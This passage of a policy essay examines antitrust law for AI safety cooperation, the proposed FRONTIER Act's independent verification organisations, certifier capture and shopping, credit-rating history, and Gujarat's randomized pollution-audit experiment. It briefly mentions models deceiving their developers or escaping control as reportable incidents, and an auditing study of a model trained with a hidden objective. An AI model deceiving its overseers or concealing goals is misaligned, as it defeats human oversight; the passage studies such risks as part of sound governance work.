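| Fix prices or divide customers | Illegal per se | None |

Safety may be a weaker defence than it sounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies would be making much the same argument if they said that racing each other made their models dangerous. They might do better to argue that a short, specific delay lets them offer a product that customers would not otherwise trust, because that benefits competition itself.

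Some agreements require a test and also delay releases. Hassabis proposed that developers voluntarily hold back each model until an outsider has tested it for 30 days. Such a rule delays every release a little to make the test possible, and a court would probably ask whether the test needed the full 30 days. Hassabis also wanted his standards body to have the power to coordinate a general slowdown, which would be much harder to defend.

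### The request for a waiver

In September 2026 Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that AI companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration dismissed the companies' efforts as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect their position from competitors. Law360 described the companies as seeking a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, which goes well beyond permission to discuss safety.

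Whether a joint slowdown would protect the leaders depends on which companies it binds. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down while Meta and Chinese developers did not, the three would lose ground, so they have a strong reason to want every competitor bound. A pause that bound everyone would preserve the current ranking. The administration's criticism is therefore more persuasive against a compulsory slowdown than against one that binds only its signatories.

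Before the September debate, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had backed a bill to create a narrow antitrust exemption, and at one stage senators secured such a provision in the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation. Gold (2026) reported both in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* on September 17. Congress was still working on the defence bill on November 17, when the former congressman Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged it to keep out provisions that could harm the AI chip industry. A draft provision gives companies no protection, so developers who cooperated in the autumn did so under existing law.

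In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks until the federal government shows more leadership. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller is less hostile to the companies but also thinks they already have more room to work together than the argument over a waiver suggests. *Allied Tube* and the 2004 Act support that view for shared tests. The view is less convincing for a joint slowdown, which neither protects.

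### What the antitrust experts answered

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether rivals need special protection if they slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities for safety. Its *AI & Antitrust* (November 17, 2026) reports that most of them opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the antitrust agencies. It quotes the experts anonymously and does not say how many held each view, so it is more useful for the arguments than as a reliable count.

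One respondent warned that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that harm competition. Another thought a standards organisation might be able to address the safety concerns under current law. A third wanted the government to regulate frontier AI in advance and leave antitrust law unchanged. At least one was open to an antitrust exemption, and feared a slippery slope if companies coordinated explicitly without an exemption or guidance.

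The main legal disagreement was over what a court may weigh. Several respondents trusted the rule of reason to separate real safety cooperation from a cartel. One replied that letting officials weigh lost competition against greater safety would exceed their expertise, and might be unlawful after *Professional Engineers*. That respondent argued that if safety can justify a restraint, so can any other popular social goal. The objection applies mainly to agreements to slow down, since companies can defend a good test by its benefits to buyers.

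Several respondents favoured a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described. A letter requires no legislation, and officials can set conditions or change their minds if the plan turns out badly. However, a letter does not stop private plaintiffs from suing, and one respondent doubted that today's agencies would handle the task well.

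### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development.

Public support alone is weak evidence of an agreement. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must contain facts that suggest the companies agreed, because competitors may say or do similar things for their own separate reasons. *Noerr* also protects statements that urge the government to act. The subscribers would have a stronger case if they could show that the companies had privately promised one another to delay particular models. They would then have to prove that the delay harmed them, for instance by leaving them with a worse chatbot for the same price.

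The companies' talks about a standards body are legal in themselves, but they could become relevant here because they brought competitors together while their leaders were calling for restraint. Lawyers usually advise companies in that position to keep an agenda and minutes and to avoid discussing release dates. Even a failed lawsuit can discourage useful cooperation, since a company may avoid harmless talks if it expects to spend years defending them.

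### Could a state authorise the cooperation?

An article in *Just Security*, an online journal of law and policy, proposed in September 2026 that states could authorise AI companies to cooperate, bypassing Congress and the federal agencies. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Parker v. Brown* (1943), federal antitrust law generally does not apply to restraints that a state imposes as its own policy. Private companies can share this immunity if the state clearly expresses a policy of displacing competition and actively supervises their conduct.

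The supervision requirement is demanding. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against North Carolina's dental board, a state agency that practising dentists controlled. The board had ordered people who were not dentists to stop whitening teeth, a service dentists also sold. Because no disinterested state official had reviewed that decision, the board had no immunity. AI companies would lack immunity for the same reason if a state let them write their own test criteria and never reviewed them. For the companies to be immune, state officials would have to examine the substance of each important decision and be able to veto or change it.

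Such supervision would supply some of what SAFA lacks, and unlike a business review letter it could also stop private lawsuits under federal antitrust law. But the state would have to employ people who understand frontier testing, and they are scarce. Companies could also seek out the state with the most lenient supervision. Congress could pass a law overriding the arrangement, and the immunity would have no effect abroad.

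### The European rules

The EU's approach to standards resembles the American one but gives companies a clearer checklist. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standardisation agreement normally raises no competition concerns if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply with the standard, and everyone can use it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. An agreement that fails one of these conditions may still be legal, but the companies must assess its effects. The guidelines also treat the conditions for obtaining a quality mark as a kind of standard, so they would apply to an AI safety label. If a trade association sets a standard and then presses others not to sell products that fall short of it, the Commission considers the purpose of that conduct to be restricting competition.

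The EU treaties explicitly forbid agreements between companies that limit "technical development". In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The carmakers were allowed to discuss technical questions about the cleaning systems, but not to agree on how far each would use the technology. AI companies that agreed to slow development would aim to make their products safer, whereas the carmakers held back a technology that made theirs cleaner. That difference could help the AI companies claim an exception, which EU law allows if an agreement's benefits reach consumers, the restrictions are indispensable and enough competition remains.

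## Would several licensed certifiers in competition prevent capture?

Antitrust law usually acts after the damage is done, as when Hydrolevel had sold everything it owned before its case against ASME reached trial. A government could instead license several certifiers and make them compete for developers' business, to try to stop any one body from gaining that much power. A start-up could then switch certifiers if one overcharged it or favoured its larger rivals, but developers could also switch because a certifier was too strict.

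### How a regulatory market works

Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, call this arrangement a regulatory market. It works in five steps:

1. The government sets the outcome it wants. This can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety.
2. Private organisations apply for a licence. Each must show that its own methods achieve the outcome.
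3. The government requires developers to hire a licensed organisation. Developers choose which one, and they can switch.
4. The organisation writes detailed requirements, monitors the developers that hired it and may fine them.
5. The government audits the results. If an organisation's clients fall short, it can restrict, suspend or revoke the licence.

Clark and Hadfield call these organisations private regulators because they would have more power than an ordinary certifier. They are supposed to compete on price and convenience but not on strictness, since all of them must achieve the same outcome. This works only if the government can tell when a regulator falls short of that outcome. If it can't, the easiest way for a regulator to win clients is to require less of them.

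In a regulatory market, unlike under SAFA, public officials would set the goals and the companies would not run the certifier. Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that legislatures lack the technical ability to write detailed rules for AI, and that leaving the rules to industry would let unelected people make choices about values. They also expect profits to draw money and engineers into testing, though they don't think the model suits every case.

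Clark and Hadfield imagined OpenAI's safety team leaving to found a private regulator. This regulator would help with the shortage of evaluators, but its founders would be judging former colleagues and might still own shares in OpenAI. Clark worked at OpenAI when he and Hadfield made the proposal and now works at Anthropic, which would be a customer in a market of private regulators.

### From Sacramento to Washington

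California considered a voluntary version in 2025. Senate Bill 813 would have had the state approve private certifiers and given developers of certified systems a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The bill failed. Its weakness was that the developers most at risk of lawsuits would have benefited most from the protection and also had the strongest reason to look for a lenient certifier.

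Connecticut chose a pilot of up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs), as American lawmakers now call licensed private certifiers. A pilot can show whether five competent organisations exist and whether developers want to hire them. But it would reveal little about whether they prevent rare disasters, because a few years would probably pass without one even if the certifiers were bad.

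The most detailed plan is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the bill on July 23 with two more members from each party. It grew out of a broader package, the Great American AI Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office.

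The House referred the bill to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, Targeted News Service reported. The provisions below come from the July text, so they may differ from what Congress eventually considers.

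### Who would need an IVO

The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It sorts developers of these models by size, based on their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | None, but it must publish a report on each new model |
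| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by an IVO, plus the yearly audit |

A company must exceed both amounts to move up. One that had spent $20 billion on AI but earned only $4 billion would not need an IVO, however dangerous its model was. The rule protects small companies from the cost of an assessment, but it also exempts a well-funded newcomer.

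Congress would set these amounts itself, and officials could raise them but not lower them. This would prevent certifiers and the developers they assess from getting the amounts lowered to bring a competitor under the IVO requirement. But officials would also need a new law to extend the requirement to smaller developers, even if dangerous models became cheap to train.

### Licences and conflicts of interest

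A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the IVOs. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its benchmarks and methods, its subcontractors, its staff's qualifications, and how it will keep up with changes in technology. The Under Secretary could approve the application only after finding that every part of the plan was adequate and that the applicant had "demonstrated its independence from the artificial intelligence industry".

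The bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write regulations defining independence. These must require IVOs to report their funding sources and check their leaders and staff for conflicts of interest. METR, which takes no money from AI companies, could probably meet even a strict definition, but a commercial IVO might get all its income from the developers it assesses. Disqualifying such an IVO would limit applicants to organisations with other funding, while allowing it would make the definition of independence much weaker than most readers would assume.

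The developer chooses its IVO. The bill requires the developer to "retain" one, which normally means hiring and paying, but the section on IVOs doesn't mention payment. For the yearly audit, the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The section on IVOs has no such rules, although the Under Secretary could add them. The section also doesn't stop a developer from replacing an IVO after a critical report.

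### From a finding to a consequence

An IVO would judge whether a developer's safety framework, management and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the bill, levels are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

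The definition sets a goal in Clark and Hadfield's sense, but a very loose one. Suppose a hypothetical model has expected benefits of $100 billion and some chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster. An IVO that puts the chance at 1% calculates an expected loss of $50 billion and approves the model, while one that puts it at 3% calculates a loss of $150 billion and rejects it. No test available today can reliably separate 1% from 3%, so the developer's choice of IVO could determine whether the model is approved. The definition also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous.

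The IVO would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it will respond, and the IVO would have seven more days to give its opinion of that response. The public would see a summary and a redacted copy. If state or federal officials thought the developer had redacted too much, they could ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions.

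The bill creates no certificate, and a developer would not need a good report from an IVO to sell a model. The bill would fine developers for failing to hire an IVO, give it access or respond to its reports, but not for receiving a bad verdict. The Secretary of Commerce, rather than the IVO, would have the power to stop a model. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a final one, and each renewal would require a new finding, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

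This arrangement limits the harm a captured IVO could do to a developer's rivals, because the IVO alone could not keep their products off the market. It offers less protection against leniency, because the Secretary can act without a referral but may not know there is a problem.

### Shopping for a verdict

A developer can shop for a verdict by applying to several certifiers and using the best result. Suppose, hypothetically, that each certifier passes an unsafe system 20% of the time, that their mistakes are independent, and that one pass is enough. As with repeated attempts at a test, the chance that at least one of three certifiers passes the system is

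1 − 0.8^3 ≈ 49%

With five certifiers, the number Connecticut allows, it would be 67%. The developer gains from being able to try again, even though no certifier in this example is dishonest or unusually careless.

A government could require passes from more than one certifier, but this would cause more safe systems to be rejected. The results below assume that each certifier also wrongly rejects a safe system 20% of the time.

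| Rule | Unsafe system gets through | Safe system gets through |
|---|---|---|
| One certifier, no second try | 20% | 80% |
| Any one of three | 49% | 99% |
| Two of three | 10% | 90% |
| All three | 1% | 51% |

Requiring approval from two of three certifiers works better than relying on one on both counts, though it triples the cost of testing and uses three sets of scarce specialists. The improvement disappears if the certifiers make the same mistakes. If all three ran the same test and always agreed, an unsafe system would get through 20% of the time under every rule. A common standard therefore reduces the benefit of shopping for a lenient certifier, but it also makes the extra certifiers less useful as a check.

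The FRONTIER Act would make it hard to hide a bad verdict, since the Under Secretary receives every report at the same time as the developer. But a developer can shop for a lenient certifier before it signs a contract. Suppose one certifier passes 40% of unsafe systems and two others pass 10% each. A developer with an unsafe system would have a 20% chance of passing if it chose a certifier at random, but if it knows their methods it can go straight to the lenient one and double that chance without first failing an assessment. IVOs would each propose their own methods, and nothing in the bill prevents a developer from interviewing all of them before it chooses. The Under Secretary's one good defence would be the power to order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate an earlier one.

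### What competition did to credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, have faced most of these conditions. US rules that relied on ratings already gave bond issuers a reason to want good ones. Investors originally paid for the ratings, but in the 1970s, as Clark and Hadfield recount, the agencies started charging the issuers, who could then choose which agency to pay.

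Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank packaging mortgages into bonds could show the same package to several rating agencies, learn roughly what grade each would give, and hire only the ones it liked. The agencies depended on few customers, and twelve banks had arranged about 80% of the mortgage-bond deals in a sample the SEC examined in 2008. The official inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

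Ratings shopping was only one cause of the failure. The agencies also relied on bad data about house prices, and an honest agency with the same models would have made many of the same mistakes. In a 2009 theoretical paper, Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed why shopping may have grown when it did. Agencies nearly always agree about a simple bond, so an issuer gains little by asking a second one. As products get more complicated, honest ratings differ more, and the most favorable of three ratings is further from the truth. Frontier AI models are at least as hard to judge as mortgage bonds, so their developers may also gain from shopping among certifiers.

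In a 2013 study, John Griffin, Jordan Nickerson and Dragon Tang tested whether issuers of collateralised debt obligations, complex securities built partly from mortgage bonds, shopped for the more lenient rating agency. If they had, securities with a single AAA rating should have failed more often than those with two, but they failed less often. Agencies seemed to be raising their own grades to match a more generous competitor, which Griffin and his colleagues call catering. In AI, a second certificate similarly adds little assurance if the second certifier has adjusted its verdict to match the first.

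### The growth of Fitch

Moody's and S&P dominated credit ratings for decades, until a third agency, Fitch, began gaining substantial market share in the late 1990s. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn used Fitch's growth to study how competition affects the quality of ratings. Fitch grew faster in some industries than others, so they could compare Moody's and S&P's corporate bond ratings where Fitch was strong with those where it was weak.

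As Fitch's share rose, the two older agencies gave higher ratings. The companies might have become safer, so Becker and Milbourn made two further checks. Ratings had become less closely matched to the interest rates investors demanded, and worse at predicting which companies would default. All three results suggest that competition made the ratings less accurate.

Fitch wasn't assigned to industries at random, so the study can't rule out that some industries both attracted Fitch and received high ratings for reasons unrelated to competition. In 2015, Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang used a method meant to remove such differences between industries and found no link between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. The case that competition inflated corporate bond ratings is therefore weaker than the 2011 paper alone suggests.

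Competition has also made ratings stricter. A.M. Best had long dominated ratings of insurance companies when S&P entered the market. Neil Doherty, Anastasia Kartasheva and Richard Phillips found in 2012 that S&P required more of an insurer than A.M. Best did for a similar grade. Strong insurers paid for the second rating anyway, because it set them apart from weaker insurers with the same A.M. Best grade.

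The two histories probably differ because the customers wanted different things. An insurer that wants to impress careful buyers gains from a demanding certifier, while an issuer that needs a certain grade to satisfy a regulation gains from a lenient one. An AI developer that hired a certifier only because the law required it would also gain from a lenient one. If hospitals and banks read and compared the reports, some developers might pay for a stricter IVO. The FRONTIER Act helps a little by making developers publish redacted reports, but a buyer would need considerable expertise to compare IVOs that use different methods.

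### Strausz's model of an honest certifier

A certifier that can't be trusted has nothing to sell, and one might expect this to keep certifiers honest. Roland Strausz examined when it does in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (2005). In his model, the maker of a bad product can offer the certifier a bribe for a pass. If the certifier accepts, it gains the money now, but buyers stop believing it and it loses its future income. It therefore refuses only if

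value of future profits ≥ bribe

In a hypothetical case simpler than Strausz's own, ten developers each bring a certifier $500,000 in profit a year. A dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, a dollar the year after 81 cents, and so on, so a permanent income starting next year is worth nine times its yearly amount. A false pass is worth $30 million to a developer.

- A single certifier earns $5 million a year, so its future is worth $45 million. It refuses the bribe.
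- Five certifiers with two clients each earn $1 million a year, and each has a future worth $9 million. Any of them would gain by accepting.

Each of the five certifiers would need to earn about $3.3 million a year, or $1.67 million from each client, to make refusing worthwhile. The single certifier could stay honest on $330,000 per client. A large certifier can therefore stay honest while charging less than the small ones, and so take their customers.

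Strausz reaches the same conclusions in general form. Honest certification requires high prices, which may exceed what an ordinary monopolist would charge, and it tends towards monopoly. High profits give Strausz's certifier a reason to stay honest, whereas Lizzeri's sole certifier used its position to take money from sellers. Breaking up a certifier like Strausz's could lower fees but destroy the trust that made its certificates worth buying.

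The argument assumes that buyers find out about a false pass. If they find out only a quarter of the time, the single certifier risks an expected $11 million to gain $30 million, so it would accept the bribe too. Frontier AI is closer to this case, because outsiders can rarely repeat a test.

For competition to prevent capture, buyers must also punish a certifier they catch issuing unreliable certifications. Clark and Hadfield cite research on S&P that raises doubts about whether they will. After errors forced S&P to withdraw some ratings and hurt its reputation, it won business back by giving more optimistic ratings than its competitors. The issuers who paid for ratings evidently cared more about getting a favorable one than about S&P's record.

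Strausz's model assumes a certifier that cares only about money, but METR has no fees to lose. In AI testing, continued access to models or a job could also serve as a bribe.

### What the government can change

Defenders of regulatory markets can answer that the credit-rating agencies never operated in one. The government required ratings without setting an outcome the agencies had to achieve, and for decades it hardly supervised them. In 2006 Congress gave the SEC more power over the agencies but barred it from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. Clark and Hadfield conclude that without strong oversight, private regulators may compete only by lowering their standards.

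A single public standard would leave companies much less room to shop among certifiers, because no certifier could attract clients with an easier test. The nearest working example is a programme for auditing makers of medical devices, in which Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept the same audit. Manufacturers choose and pay one of several approved auditors, but governments decide what the auditors must check, and officials accompany some of them on their visits. The number of participating manufacturers grew from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018, with 14 auditors to serve them. Such a market can therefore grow, but Clark and Hadfield thought it was too early to judge whether the audits worked.

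The FRONTIER Act directs the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for assessments, but each IVO would bring its own benchmarks and methods. This lets IVOs invent better tests, a main purpose of a regulatory market, but also lets them differ in strictness. A compromise would be to make every IVO run a small common set of tests and let it add others. Officials could then compare results on the common set and investigate any IVO whose clients did unusually well.

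Revoking a licence is the bill's main penalty for a bad IVO. The Under Secretary would have to revoke it after finding, for example, that the IVO had misled officials about its plan or lost its independence, or that technology had made its methods obsolete. An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified failed to reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. It could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer hadn't carried out, which gives IVOs a strong reason to document the problems they find.

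But an IVO that loses its licence loses only its future profits, which it already stood to lose in Strausz's model. In the hypothetical market, a small certifier with $9 million at stake would still accept a $30 million bribe, even if it could lose its licence. An additional $25 million penalty would deter it if officials were sure to catch it. The bill's section on IVOs sets heavy fines for developers but none for IVOs, though knowingly lying to a federal agency can be a crime under other law.

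The bill also protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Someone who was killed or seriously injured, or their family, could win only by proving wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $10 billion in property could recover nothing from the IVO. Some protection is reasonable, since no small nonprofit could survive a claim that large, and few would apply for a licence if they had to bear the risk. However, Clark and Hadfield list protection from lawsuits among the reasons that credit-rating agencies escaped responsibility for bad ratings. A limit on damages would have kept some pressure on IVOs without bankrupting them over an honest mistake.

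### Checking outcomes that hardly ever happen

Clark and Hadfield's examples of outcome checks are things officials can count or test, such as car accidents, illegal bank transactions, and drones that hackers break into. A government can revoke a private regulator's licence if the cars that regulator oversees crash too often. Such checks are less useful for catastrophes, because the aim is to prevent every one.

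Suppose a good IVO approves models that each have a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and a bad one approves models that each have a 1% chance. Each IVO oversees ten models for five years. The good IVO has about a 95% chance (0.999^50) of seeing no catastrophes in that time, and the bad one has about a 61% chance (0.99^50). Officials who revoke licences only after a catastrophe would therefore probably renew both.

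Officials would have to judge independent verification organizations (IVOs) by less serious events. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including stolen model weights, loss of control over a model, and a model's attempts to deceive its developer in ways that materially raise the risk. Officials could compare the number and severity of incidents at each IVO's clients with what its reports had predicted. They could also have another IVO or a government institute repeat an assessment without warning. Both methods need a public agency with its own experts.

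A regulator can be too overstretched to supervise certifiers properly, as happened at the Federal Aviation Administration. It let Boeing's own staff do much of the checking of Boeing's aircraft, but kept the power to supervise them. Government investigators found in 2015 that one inspector, responsible for nearly 400 people who did such work at manufacturers, had reviewed only nine of them in a year. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. An IVO would be more independent of the developer than Boeing's staff were of Boeing, but the Under Secretary's office could become just as overstretched.

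The July bill did little to prevent that. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the Under Secretary's position rests on a single line among the definitions. Whoever held it would have 180 days to write several sets of regulations, and would then receive every framework, incident report and IVO assessment. Developers' registration fees could cover only the cost of running the register. A developer could weaken the system by influencing this one office, or by persuading Congress to keep it short of staff, without having to capture several IVOs.

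### Would a few certifiers dominate anyway?

Clark and Hadfield acknowledge that competition among regulators is hard to sustain if only two or three companies develop a given kind of AI. They envisioned a government supervising perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of a thousand companies. The FRONTIER Act's highest category would probably contain only a handful of developers. With six developers spread across five IVOs, four IVOs would have one client each and would lose all their assessment income if that client left.

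The bill's timetable might start the market with a monopoly. Very large developers would have to hire an IVO within a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with capacity to take on work. If no second IVO qualified by then, they would all have to use the first, unless it had room for only some of them. That IVO would then have a head start on any later one. But if the requirement took effect only after several IVOs were licensed, the shortage of evaluators could delay it indefinitely.

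Other regulated markets have also become concentrated. Ten credit-rating agencies had official US recognition when Clark and Hadfield wrote, but Moody's and S&P dominated the market. The Legal Services Act 2007 replaced lawyers' self-regulation in England and Wales with a system of approved regulators, which Clark and Hadfield consider close to their model. In practice, most of the nine regulators oversaw a particular branch of the profession, so the typical solicitor had little choice of regulator. Four accounting firms audit nearly all the largest US public companies, though no law limits the number to four.

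A government can cap each certifier's share of the market, as Clark and Hadfield suggest. With six developers and a cap of one third, the market would need at least three IVOs. The cap would keep any one of them from becoming indispensable. But an IVO at its limit could not win more clients by doing better work, and a developer might have to accept a worse certifier because the best one was full. A cap also limits the advantage of size that Strausz identified, so it needs stronger outcome checks to compensate.

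The FRONTIER Act has no cap. It would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand, what keeps others out and how independent they are from the AI industry. The office could only recommend changes, but its regular reports would give Congress early notice of a monopoly. Congress had no such notice while regulators were writing credit ratings into one rule after another.

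Concentration matters most when a certifier does something wrong. In 2005 US prosecutors had strong evidence that the accounting firm KPMG had sold illegal tax shelters. They accepted $456 million and supervision of the firm instead of going to trial, partly because a conviction might have destroyed it and left only three large auditors. An Under Secretary with two working IVOs would face the same choice, since revoking one licence would give the other a monopoly and might leave some developers with no assessor.

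Stricter licensing can also cause a shortage of certifiers. After a scandal over faulty breast implants, the EU tightened its requirements for the private bodies that certify medical devices. Too few of them qualified in time, and in 2023 the EU had to give manufacturers until 2027 or 2028 to comply. Better certifiers may have been worth the delay, but regulators' threats to remove even one more certifier became less believable while manufacturers were waiting for certification.

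A public tester could make the threat of revocation believable again. If CAISI had the staff to take over a suspended IVO's clients for a few months, the Under Secretary could revoke the IVO's licence without leaving those clients unassessed. The same staff could repeat IVOs' tests and help new IVOs qualify. But Congress would have to pay for much of the expertise that a regulatory market is meant to draw from private investors.

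## Which other safeguards have been proposed, and what supports them?

A licensed certifier still depends on the developer that chooses and pays it. Other proposals would take that choice away from developers, make someone lose money over a bad verdict, or have a public agency run the tests. Almost none has a track record in AI, so most of the evidence comes from other industries.

### Random assignment and pooled payment

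The best experiment on paying auditors took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, a court-ordered scheme required heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by a private firm they hired and paid. The scheme had safeguards on paper. The state's pollution board recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false readings could lose its certification. But plants were paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that cost around 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile mill, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

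Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the board in 2009 and 2010. The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 under the old system and randomly chose 233 for a new one, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
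- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees depending on how closely their readings matched the colleges'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found 59% of plants above it. Auditors also favoured readings that looked unremarkable. In their reports, 73% of readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

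Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that by 80%, to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest firms.

Pollution at the plants also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a measure that puts different pollutants on one scale. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many remained above it. Those plants had the most reason to cut pollution, since the board kept its harshest penalties for extreme polluters. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off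 water or electricity at about a tenth of the plants.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three parts together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect, but every auditor in the new system got it at the same time. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. If nobody checks the readings, a plant can get around a flat fee by paying the auditor on the side, and checks do little if a reputation for leniency still helps an auditor win clients.

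The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objected that the old system was so bad that beating it proved little, and that some Indian states already used independent, randomly assigned audits for small building works. On this view, the experiment mattered mainly because it gave officials the momentum to overcome resistance inside the board. The reform that followed fits this view. Under new guidelines in 2015, software began assigning auditors at random across the state, and plants now pay a fixed cost, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. 3ie, the nonprofit that supported the study, credits the reform partly to local conditions: a court had ordered the audits, the board had helped run the experiment, and even industry and the auditors agreed the old system was failing.

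### How far Gujarat carries over to AI

Random assignment and pooled payment would prevent the most direct form of capture, in which a developer rewards a lenient evaluator with fees or repeat business. The FRONTIER Act does not prevent this. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent research into alternatives to developer payment. Tech Policy Press published a plan for funding independent assessors that addresses the same problem, since many assessors are small and therefore vulnerable to dependence on the AI companies they assess.

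But Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and a plant could hardly befriend them all. Suppose five evaluators are qualified to test frontier models and a government draws one at random for each developer every year. The chance that a given evaluator will be assigned to a given developer at least once in five years is

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

A developer would therefore have good reason to stay on friendly terms with all five, and could do so by offering research grants, early access or the prospect of a job. The draw would also have to exclude evaluators with a conflict of interest or the wrong expertise, which might leave only one.

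Spot checks are harder to copy too. The colleges used the same instruments as the auditors and measured something with a true value. But two honest teams testing an AI model can get different scores because they chose different harnesses or because scores vary between runs. With six developers, checking 20% of assessments would mean about one check a year. A government could afford to check every assessment of so few companies, but it would need a second set of specialists.

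Evaluators can be tested on a model with a planted flaw, which provides a known answer that ordinary evaluations lack. Marks and colleagues did this at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the one that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data. A regulator could use such exercises to decide which evaluators qualify, or to set their pay, though an evaluator that recognised the exercise would probably work harder than usual.

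A compulsory levy on developers could pay for a central fund. If they paid voluntarily, three or four companies could threaten to stop. The levy would also have to be large, since Gujarat's flat fee was nearly twice what plants had been paying. Payment reform matters less for METR, which depends on developers for access rather than fees. Honest reports changed behaviour in Gujarat because the board acted on them, but the FRONTIER Act attaches no automatic penalty to a bad assessment.

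### Mandatory insurance

The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* starts from the same conflict of interest but instead proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that whoever judges the risk has their own capital at stake.

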